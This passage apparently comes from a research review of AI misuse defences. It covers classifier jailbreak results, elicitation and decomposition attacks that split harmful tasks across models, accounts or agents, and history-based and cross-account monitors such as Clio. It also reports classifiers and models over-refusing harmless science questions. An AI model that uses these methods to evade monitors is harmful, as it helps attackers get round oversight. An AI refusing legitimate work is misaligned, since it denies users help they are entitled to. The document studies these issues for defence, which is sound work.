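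| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% for the final design. The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few flaws. If the final design had been as weak as the first generation, they would have expected between three and four flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation assumes attempts are independent, but testers learn as they go. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

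How much refusals fell also depends on the comparison. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the four designs, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

Jailbreaks that get past these classifiers often make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised a set of difficult science questions in two ways, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. An attacker who asks harmless questions doesn't need a disguise, so the model's answers don't lose this accuracy.

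### Measuring what harmless answers teach

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested how useful that best work is as training data. They used eight hazardous-chemistry tasks from Sharma and colleagues' research. Anthropic's classifiers were specifically meant to block these tasks. The strong model in most experiments was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. The weak models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all open-weight models that other people had already altered so that they would not refuse. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

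The researchers fine-tuned each weak model on the strong model's answers to harmless questions, then graded it on the eight harmful tasks. They removed potentially harmful material before training, so a provider could not have prevented the effect just by getting better at recognizing harmful answers.

A weak model trained on a safeguarded strong model's answers might improve for reasons unrelated to the strong model, such as practice at writing procedures or exposure to facts available in any library. The team therefore also trained each weak model on its own answers to similar questions and, separately, on passages from open chemistry textbooks. If either had worked as well, the strong model's answers would have added nothing.

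The team reports uplift as the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR). Its stricter grading method scores answers from 0 to 8. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly 1.3 points, judging by the paper's conversion of 0.14 points into about 11% of the gap. Suppose the weak model scores 2.7, the strong model 4.0 and the fine-tuned model 3.2. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{3.2 - 2.7}{4.0 - 2.7} = \frac{0.5}{1.3} \approx 38\%.$$

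The researchers calculated this percentage for each task and averaged the results with equal weight. They left out any task on which the strong model's lead was less than four standard errors, because dividing by a tiny or uncertain gap produces meaningless percentages. The average therefore covers only tasks on which the strong model was clearly better than the weak one.

### Results

Training on harmless answers recovered between 24.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 38.8% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the gap under the stricter grading. A looser method that counts expected keywords gave 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Training on textbooks or on a weak model's own answers produced little improvement and sometimes made the model worse.

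To test whether the textbooks failed only because they were not written as questions and answers, the team converted textbook sections into that form and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The result was −1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the format does not explain the difference. The strong model's answers provided something useful that these textbooks did not. But the textbooks ranged from high-school to undergraduate level, so the comparison does not show that other public sources, such as specialist journals and manuals, would also fail.

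| Training data for Llama 3.3 70B | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbook passages | −4.6% |
| Textbook passages as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main experiment | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safeguard comparison | 33.7% |
| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safeguard comparison | 50.9% |

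Harmless answers from each new model in Anthropic's and OpenAI's series produced more uplift in the same open-weight model, Llama. The uplift reached 71.1% with answers from Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model. The researchers measured uplift against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so this figure means that Llama came most of the way to a strong model of the previous year, not to Claude 4 Opus. On one task, the fine-tuned Llama overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored about 180%.

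More data also helped, though some tasks kept improving up to 10,000 examples while others stopped improving at about 500. In slides about the work, Kaunismaa and colleagues say that about 1,000 examples are enough for significant uplift. A provider trying to detect the collection while it is under way may therefore have only about 1,000 harmless exchanges to find among all its traffic.

Uplift fell steeply as the training subject became less similar to the target. Answers from the closest harmless subject recovered 33.7% of the gap, and answers from the same branch of chemistry that did not involve the same practical skill recovered 28.6%. Two sets of answers from a neighbouring branch recovered only 11.2% and 7.4%. Answers from a more distant science recovered 16.9%, which was more than expected, but one of the eight "chemistry" tasks belonged mostly to that science, which inflated the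 figure.

This pattern is evidence that the models learned more than a style. Answers on distant subjects were similar in length and layout to answers on close ones, so if Llama had only learned a better model's style, training on answers about distant subjects should have worked nearly as well. The pattern is also somewhat encouraging for defenders, because it limits how much harmless content they would have to control.

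It is less clear what the models did learn. On four of the tasks, the researchers checked how often Llama's answers contained a correct overall plan. On one task, the share rose from zero to 11% after training, so harmless data can lead a model to produce a harmful fact that it had not produced before, though 11% is only four or five of the 40 answers per task. On another, the share fell from 23% to zero, and on the remaining two it hardly changed. Most of the uplift probably came from better handling of details rather than new knowledge of what to do.

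### How much the refusals helped

If harmless answers teach so much, a safeguard that blocks only harmful ones might seem pointless. To find out, Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmful answers, leaving out any that mentioned the chemicals in the test tasks. Those answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers on the closest subject. An attacker restricted to harmless answers thus lost

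$$\frac{50.9 - 33.7}{50.9} \approx 34\%$$

of the uplift. Refusals removed about a third of the benefit and left about two thirds.

The team had to jailbreak Claude to get the harmful answers, which may have biased this comparison. If the jailbreak had lowered the quality of those answers, Llama would have learned less from them than it should have, and the safeguards would appear weaker than they are. The researchers doubt this happened, because the same jailbreak slightly raised Claude's average score on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, from 2.75 to 2.85.

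Changing the source model had a larger effect than the safeguards did. Llama learned more from harmless answers by Claude 4 Opus than from harmful answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Releasing a stronger model may therefore help attackers more, even if its refusals are just as good.

A system guarded by Anthropic's classifiers refused 99.92% of ordinary chemistry questions put to it directly, yet it yielded uplift comparable to that of an unguarded model (49.0% versus 47.2%). So the refusal rate on an obvious set of questions is a poor guide to how much useful training data a system will supply.

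### How far to trust the grading

Nobody tested the models' instructions in a laboratory, so the results depend on how well the researchers graded text. The keyword method, from Sharma and colleagues, counts how many expected technical details an answer contains. The stricter method, anchored comparison, has another language model compare an answer with reference answers on three or four parts of the task. A score of 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

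Human chemical-weapons experts compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. Anchored comparison matched their choice of the better answer 88% of the time. The keyword method matched it 75% of the time, barely more than the 72% that always choosing the longer answer would have achieved. The keyword method was also worse than length at matching how strongly the experts preferred one answer to the other. Its 61.5% figure therefore deserves little weight.

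The 88% also needs some qualification. The judge compared two answers directly in that trial, but in the main experiments it compared each answer with references. The experts covered only half of the tasks.

Another test scored expert-checked, published laboratory procedures for harmless chemistry. Anchored comparison gave them an average of 4.6 points, versus 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 0.8 for Llama's. The keyword method gave the published procedures about the same score as Llama's answers and about half the score of Claude's. The keyword method seems to give higher scores to answers that resemble what a strong model would write, whether or not they are right.

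Both methods miss many errors. When the team had a language model insert realistic mistakes into good answers, anchored comparison lowered the score for 50.9% of the mistakes and the keyword method for 10.5%. This is a serious limitation because a single mistake can ruin a whole procedure in this field. An answer could score much closer to the strong model's and still fail in practice, and the strong model's own answers might fail too. The score gains are good evidence that answers improved in ways experts would usually recognize, but they do not measure how much more likely anyone is to succeed.

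Length could also have biased the judge's scores, since longer answers tend to contain more detail. On the most sensitive task, 1,000 extra characters raised Llama's score by up to 0.14 points. At that rate, if fine-tuning had only doubled the length of its answers from 4,000 to 8,000 characters, the score would have risen by about 0.56 points, or 44% of the gap, which is more than the whole effect in the main experiment. The researchers therefore held answers to about 6,200 characters in every experiment except the one on the amount of data, so the finding that more data brings more uplift is less secure.

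### Older models and a single field

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024, and much stronger proprietary and open-weight models are now available. It is hard to predict what the same experiment would find today, because a stronger open-weight model gains less from training on a given source model's answers, while a stronger source model provides better answers to train on. Kaunismaa and colleagues' data show only the second effect, because they changed the source model but kept the weak model fixed. They advise developers to reassess the uplift often.

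All of these figures come from one team and one hazardous field. In their slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in fields that rely more on factual knowledge. Their results give some reason to expect it to work less well there, since training added few new facts. But a strong model might mention facts that a weak model lacks in passing when answering harmless questions.

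### The cost of covering harmless science

Since uplift comes mainly from nearby subjects, a provider could try to block those subjects too. This would hurt students, teachers and working scientists, who are already refused more often than average refusal rates suggest. Sharma and colleagues' later classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a broad academic test and 26% of those from a graduate-level one. If one request in 1,000 were a graduate-level chemistry question, refusing 26% of those questions would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A provider could easily overlook that increase, even though a research chemist would find the service close to unusable.

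Some of these errors happen because the classifier cannot follow advanced chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer wrong refusals while blocking the same number of attacks. Methods that use less compute may make more of these errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, which is one reason to have a second stage.

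However, if a provider blocked harmless chemistry on purpose, even a perfectly accurate classifier would refuse requests that the provider knew were harmless.

Anthropic made a related choice in 2026 with its model Fable 5, although its stated concern was direct misuse of biology, not elicitation attacks. Anthropic says it expected many false positives at launch and accepted them because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. It blocked flagged requests and sent them to a less capable model. After an update in August 2026, it still blocked a large fraction of biology requests that could serve good or bad ends, and it advised against using Fable models for professional biology research.

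A small test on the website seconds0.pages.dev gives a rough idea of how many harmless questions such a rule can block. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, while an older Claude model answered all of them. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a block on every high-school biology question. False positives can also occur outside biology. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might get more of them while the company refined its classifiers for requests about developing AI models.

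Sending a blocked request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, and it might also reduce uplift, because answers from weaker models made worse training data in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments. The size of any reduction depends on the substitute model. In August, Anthropic's substitute for blocked biology requests was Claude Opus 5, which is much newer than the Claude 4 Opus that produced the 71.1% result.

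Broad blocking also achieves less when someone can get the same answer elsewhere. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models one legitimate question about a laboratory technique. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered it, and a specialist graded both answers at 85%, above the 75% for Claude Opus 5. One question from one specialist is weak evidence about the models in general, but here the refusal inconvenienced a legitimate user and withheld only information that free, downloadable models could provide.

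Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could instead vet users who want advanced scientific help, and that developers of open-weight models could test before release how much fine-tuning improves them at harmful tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise calls for risk assessments that include malicious fine-tuning, and describes careful selection of the original training data as a leading way to make open-weight models harder to adapt for harmful use. Tests before release can only use the source models available at the time. Llama 3.3 70B gained 38.8% from the answers of one Claude model and 71.1% from those of a later one. By the time the later model was available, Llama's developer could no longer withdraw Llama.

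## Experiments on harmful tasks split into harmless requests

An elicitation attack requires training a model, but a decomposition attack only requires requesting the parts of a task and combining the answers. Researchers have measured how well decomposition attacks work, and how much better a monitor detects them when it reads a user's whole history instead of one exchange.

### What two models can do together

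In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weak models that comply. They tested the pairs on four kinds of task: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets that lower a reader's opinion of a politician. The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The weak models included open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

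The table shows some of the largest gains. Each score for a weak model alone is its best result, whether it attempted the task whole or in parts.

| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
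| Explicit images, average of three sets | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 6.0% | 0.3% | 32.7% |

These gains came from the strong model's work on the difficult parts, not from splitting the task alone. When Llama 2 70B did every part of the coding tasks itself, its success rate rose only from 2.0% to 3.3%, and Mistral 7B did worse on split tasks than on whole ones. Mixtral, which could already write flawed code 25% of the time, reached only 31% with the strong model's help.

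A developer who tested Claude 3 Opus alone on the coding tasks would have recorded no successes and missed the 43% success rate that someone could achieve by adding a second model. Success rates also tended to rise when either model in the pair was better, so Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in service.

The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, which a language model had also invented. But modest grading errors could hardly produce a jump from 3% to 43%. The evidence on tweets is weaker because GPT-4 simulated all the readers' opinions.

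The choice of tasks is also a problem, because someone who can get an answer by asking directly has no reason to split the question. Brown and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on covert misuse that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example hacking tasks.

### Questions that are both refused and hard

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to fix this. The benchmark includes only questions that strong, guarded models refuse, since otherwise there would be no safeguard to get around. The questions must also be too hard for weak models, or the strong model would give an attacker no extra help.

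Earlier tests usually failed to meet one of these conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set of questions about hazardous knowledge. With a simple jailbreak, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% on parts of another benchmark, HarmBench.

The team had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate questions. To exclude impossible ones, they kept the 4,042 on which several strong, compliant models agreed about the answer. They then kept the 1,227 that guarded models refused. Finally, they kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five attempts, which left 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. The small number left suggests that guarded models often refuse questions that weak models can already answer.

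Agreement between models is only a proxy for correctness, since the models could share a mistake. But the questions seem to measure ability in biology. Across ten models, BSD scores correlated at 0.94 with a general measure of biological reasoning, compared with 0.11 for scores on WMDP's biology questions.

The researchers scored each attack by how many of the 50 multiple-choice biology questions it answered correctly, with at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. They compared direct questions, four jailbreaks and decomposition. The table gives results for the best jailbreak on each model and for the improved version of the decomposition attack.

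| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Decomposition beat jailbreaks by far the most with GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question. With models that refused less, jailbreaks did about as well as decomposition or better. As developers get better at blocking jailbreaks, decomposition may therefore become relatively more attractive to attackers.

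The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift, because a refusal scores zero while a guess is sometimes right. The weak model scored close to random guessing. If that means 25%, as it would with four options per question, then

$$\Delta = 50.6 - 25 \approx 26 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Fifty questions is also a small sample. With a different fifty, a score near 50% could easily change by seven points.

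The researchers also tested whether splitting a question just makes models reason more thoroughly. On WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer anyway, splitting lowered its accuracy. The gain on BSD therefore came from getting answers the model would otherwise have withheld. Brown and colleagues add that this makes WMDP a poor basis for measuring misuse, which makes the leakage Glukhov and colleagues measured on it less significant in practice.

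However, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%, which suggests that many did not appear harmless. Under the strict definition of a decomposition attack, a classifier should allow every part, so BSD measures both aggregate misuse and requests that ordinary refusals can still stop.

### Split tasks for AI agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. The agents work in a simulated company with its own databases, file storage and chat. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with records.

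The researchers designed each task as a chain of dependent steps, so that it would divide naturally. A language model then turned each task into an average of six requests. Three separate guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, judged about 97% of these requests harmless when they read them one at a time. That is much closer to aggregate misuse than BSD comes, but the remaining 3% still matters. If flags fall independently, a task with six parts has about a 17% chance of containing at least one that a guard would stop:

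$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.17.$$

Seven agents attempted every task twice, once whole and once in parts. The researchers cleared the conversation before each part, so the agent could see its earlier work only through the changes it had made in the company's systems. An attack succeeded only if the agent met every condition for the task, such as a particular entry appearing in a database.

Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split into parts, these agents refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of cases, and their success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, the small open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

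Agent mistakes, rather than refusals, caused between 67.9% and 97.2% of the failures on split tasks, so more competent agents could succeed more often even if they refused just as often. But greater general ability did not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

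It is less clear how much an attacker gains from the guarded agents. To check that weak models could not do the tasks, the researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model without refusals, which completed none. But the open-weight GLM-5.3 completed at least 42.7% of the tasks when they were split into parts. An attacker could run it privately and try to train away its refusals. Compared with that option, a closed model might give the attacker little or no extra help.

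### What a history adds

Guards approve nearly all the parts, so a monitor needs information beyond the current request. Brown and colleagues measured how much a user's history helps. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen unsafe item higher than a randomly chosen safe one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for random scoring to 1 for perfect ranking.

Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard model, had an AUC of 0.60 on single requests from decomposition attacks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, its AUC rose to 0.76 on decomposition attacks and 0.89 on jailbreaks. The researchers labelled a request unsafe if it came from a BSD question and safe if it came from a WMDP question. A harmless part of a BSD question was therefore labelled unsafe only because of its origin, which a model reading that part alone may be unable to detect.

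Brown and colleagues kept a buffer of each user's most suspicious requests, however old. The simplest way to use history, giving a classifier the user's most recent requests, loses older evidence as new requests arrive. Their system uses the trained Llama Guard to score each request separately and saves the 30 with the highest scores. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the saved ones together and decides whether the user seems to be pursuing something harmful. If so, the system denies further requests.

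With Llama 3 70B reading the buffer, AUC rose from 0.71 for a single request to 0.86 for a user. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A user's history is therefore of limited use unless the model reading it can infer how the requests fit together. Both versions also produced many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

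History can also help a monitor that follows fixed rules. *NEXUS* (2026) describes an agent monitor that records which sensitive information has come up earlier in a session. If the agent later tries to send any of it outside, the monitor flags that step, even though an outgoing message is normally harmless. In a test with 120 sessions, the monitor caught every critical step with memory and none without it. The rules were adequate, but without memory the monitor lacked the facts to apply them. However, the test covered four known patterns, and fixed rules are less suited to a combination that nobody has anticipated.

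### Re-reading everything at each turn

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor in 2025 that needs neither fixed rules nor a buffer. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi explain how it works and test it on new transcripts. When a request arrives, the monitor adds it to the list of the user's earlier requests. A language model reads the full list and estimates the probability that the requests together serve a harmful goal. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the conversation. Otherwise the assistant answers, and the monitor repeats the process at the next request.

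Suppose a pupil wants a tutor's help with a graded essay. The first request, to explain a chapter, might score 0.05. A request for a thesis statement could raise the score to 0.2, and one for three supporting quotations could raise it to 0.4. A request for help with an opening paragraph might then bring it to 0.7, above a threshold of 0.5. The last request is no worse than the others, but the score rises because together they look like an essay.

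Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful tasks and 583 ordinary ones from Chen and colleagues' dataset. Each harmful task consists of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and invented the results of its actions, so no real system was involved. The researchers made a second version of the harmful conversations that included unrelated, ordinary requests, as real histories usually do.

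They then compared monitors at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary conversations. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, recall was 78% when it read only the agent's current message and 96% when it read the whole conversation. The plainest of Chen and colleagues' own prompts reached 94%. Reading the whole conversation also gave a higher AUC on all nine models that ran both versions. The unrelated requests lowered recall by at most five points across the Gemma monitors.

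A large model is not essential for this job. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen and colleagues tried ten models and found that a small one with carefully written instructions beat more expensive reasoning models. The new tests partly support this. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model had a recall of 88% when it read whole conversations, compared with 97% for a 27-billion-parameter version and 93% for Llama 3.1 70B. But the instructions with worked examples, which did well in the original study, did badly with Gemma. With them, Gemma gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of ordinary conversations, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the limit.

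Re-reading has a cost that grows quickly with the length of the conversation. If a conversation has $N$ messages of equal length $\ell$, a monitor that reads each message once reads $N\ell$ words. A monitor that starts from the beginning after every message reads

$$\ell(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{\ell N(N+1)}{2}.$$

Over 30 messages, about the average here, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each message processes 465 message-lengths instead of 30, or 15.5 times as much. A provider can reduce the computation by running the monitor only at certain messages or by using a small model.

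The monitor's output also takes time to generate, and the user has to wait for it if the system withholds each answer until the verdict is ready. A short verdict without step-by-step reasoning was usually the better choice. Asking Qwen3.6 to reason step by step before each verdict made its output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered its AUC. With Gemma, the same instruction made the output 49 to 80 times as long and raised AUC by at most 0.036.

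These results come from attackers who do not react to the monitor. In a small test by Pramod and colleagues, another model reworded recorded conversations to avoid detection, and at most 5 of 40 evaded the monitor while remaining harmful. That model could not change what the agent had done, so a real attacker who could start again with different requests might succeed much more often.

### How early a monitor must act

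Recall counts a flag as a success even if the agent has already sent out stolen data. Chen and colleagues set a deadline in their scoring, the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, but they gave full credit to a monitor that flagged the first request, before there was any evidence.

Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window,

$$W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}],$$

where $E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the action that completes the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between these points. The median window lasts ten messages. In one conversation of 72 messages, numbered from zero, it runs from message 25 to message 68.

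The table shows results for Gemma 4, again with false alarms on at most 10% of ordinary conversations. "Extract and evaluate" uses one model call to pick out suspicious quotations and another to score them.

| What the monitor does | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Judges the purpose of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
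| Reads the whole conversation, judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Extract and evaluate | 93% | 50% |

Almost all the mistimed flags were early. For the monitor that judged the whole conversation's purpose, this was partly due to the scoring method. The window starts when the agent acts, and this monitor often flagged the user's request one message earlier. When the researchers ignored scores on messages that the agent had not written, the share of the monitor's flags that fell inside the window rose from 17% to 41%.

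Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the flags that came earlier still and found that 18 fell on preparatory steps, such as drafting a document that could later do harm. Two fell on actions that were already harmful, so the label for $E$ was late, and one had no basis. Stopping an attacker during preparation helps the defender, but people with innocent aims also draft documents and look things up, so a monitor that reacts to preparation is likely to stop some of them too.

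The percentages in the last column are also too high, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same conversations they scored it on. When they fixed the threshold beforehand on separate ordinary conversations, the best monitor's share in the window fell from 50% to 38%, and the share for the monitor judging overall purpose fell from 17% to 4%. The start of the window is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose it, and a second model picked exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 conversations.

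The harm window also fits aggregate misuse poorly, because it begins when the agent does something harmful. In aggregate misuse, every answer is harmless and the harm happens elsewhere. The labelling model found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations. The timing scores exclude these conversations, although they are the closest to aggregate misuse.

For aggregate misuse, a better deadline is the last answer the attacker needs. In 479 of the 582 original tasks, the goal becomes achievable only at the final request, so a monitor would have the whole conversation to notice the misuse. But acting just before the deadline might not be enough, because an attacker who already has six of seven answers may be able to get the last one from a textbook or another company's model.

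### Monitors that need one visible history

All these monitors depend on having the parts of the task in one place. The buffer that Brown and colleagues built requires the user to keep the same account, and the sequential monitor reads a single conversation. Both lose their advantage if a user spreads the parts over several accounts.

Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the history in DecompBench to imitate such an attacker. But their agents worked on one company's systems throughout, so that company could have compared the changes even if the AI provider could not. That comparison isn't possible when the answers are only text and the user combines them on a private computer.

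Some agents divide work among other agents, which creates the same problem inside a single service. Each helper may receive only one harmless part of a harmful task. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the coordinating agent, since its record includes every part it sends out. This works only if the defender can read that record, which an attacker can prevent by running the coordinator privately.

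### False alarms on legitimate multi-step work

Reading more of a user's history also creates more chances to misjudge it. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each verdict. If the verdicts were independent, an innocent conversation with 30 of them would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm:

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26.$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because each verdict is based on mostly the same text as the one before. Long projects are still more exposed than short questions, and serious work in science or software often takes many steps. A pupil revising for an exam might also send the same requests as one who wants an essay written for them.

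The 10% limit on false alarms in Pramod and colleagues' tests is high for a real service. If one conversation in 10,000 were misuse, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct at that limit. The researchers tested three main monitors with Gemma on both split tasks and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take over an agent. In five of those six cases, no usable threshold kept false alarms to 2%.

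Monitors also wrongly flagged conversations in which the assistant refused. The researchers changed the endings of harmful conversations so that the assistant declined at the first harmful step. The monitor that judged overall purpose still flagged between 82% and 99% of these on the nine models with a usable threshold. The refusal itself often triggered the flag, because a message declining to help with apparent fraud mentions fraud. Monitors that judged the agent's actions almost never flagged the refusal, but most still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations because of earlier steps.

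Some of these flags can be useful, since a provider might reasonably want to know about a user who keeps making such requests. But the flags take up reviewers' time when the assistant has already prevented the harm. Pramod and colleagues caution against treating high AUC scores as proof that these monitors are ready to block real traffic.

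## Experiments on monitors that compare many accounts

To catch a task spread over several accounts, a provider has to find a few related requests among everything its users send. By 2024, Anthropic had a tool that compares accounts, but it works on stored conversations. Researchers have since built monitors that compare accounts before the model answers. How well these monitors work depends largely on how many innocent users send the same requests as the attacker.

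### Clio and the problem of delay

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described in *Clio* how Anthropic sorts stored conversations by subject without having staff read them all. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups these lists into clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Finally, a language model gives each cluster a title and a short description for analysts to browse.

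In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio identified the right subject category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has exposed misuse that nobody could have found in a single conversation. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

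Those were bulk operations. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, because it identifies only patterns that many conversations share. A harmful task split into seven requests could easily go unnoticed in clusters of thousands of conversations.

Clio is also too slow to stop misuse as it happens. It processes a batch of past conversations, and Anthropic acts on a suspicious cluster only after authorised staff have reviewed it, by which time the users already have their answers.

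Comparing accounts also creates a privacy risk. For ordinary reports, Clio leaves private details out of conversation summaries and cluster descriptions. It also drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster that still reveals private information. In safety investigations, Anthropic skips these last two protections and can trace results to individual accounts, since it could not otherwise act on the results. Instead, it lets only a few staff see them.

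Even the full set of protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that held invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. An outside audit of Clio failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors did not consider an attacker as capable as theirs. The risk has become more pressing because Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, has let three outside research groups use it on roughly 250,000 conversations each.

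### How an online monitor compares accounts

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a monitor that checks each request before the model acts on it. They designed it to defend against cyberattacks in which one AI agent coordinates others working through separate accounts.

The process starts with a standard monitor, a language model that reads one agent's conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then computes an embedding of the same conversation and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster. The measure of similarity is the dot product,

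$$e \cdot c = e_1c_1 + e_2c_2 + \dots + e_dc_d,$$

where $e$ is the new embedding, $c$ is a cluster's centre and $d$ is the number of entries in each.

Suppose embeddings have only two entries. A new conversation has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and two clusters have centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The embedding's dot products with the centres are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first cluster is closer. If the minimum similarity for joining a cluster is 0.7, the conversation joins the first cluster, whose centre shifts slightly towards the new embedding. If the minimum is 0.9, the conversation starts a new cluster.

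Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. The system adds up the $k$ highest scores and triggers a closer review if the total exceeds one threshold and each of the $k$ scores exceeds a second, lower one. The second threshold keeps one very suspicious user from making a whole cluster look like a campaign. Suppose $k$ is four, the total must exceed 1.2 and each score must exceed 0.25. Four conversations with scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 add up to 1.40, so they trigger a review, although a monitor that refused only conversations scoring above 0.8 would have allowed all four. One conversation at 0.95 and three at 0.10 add up to 1.25 but don't trigger a review, because three of the scores are too low.

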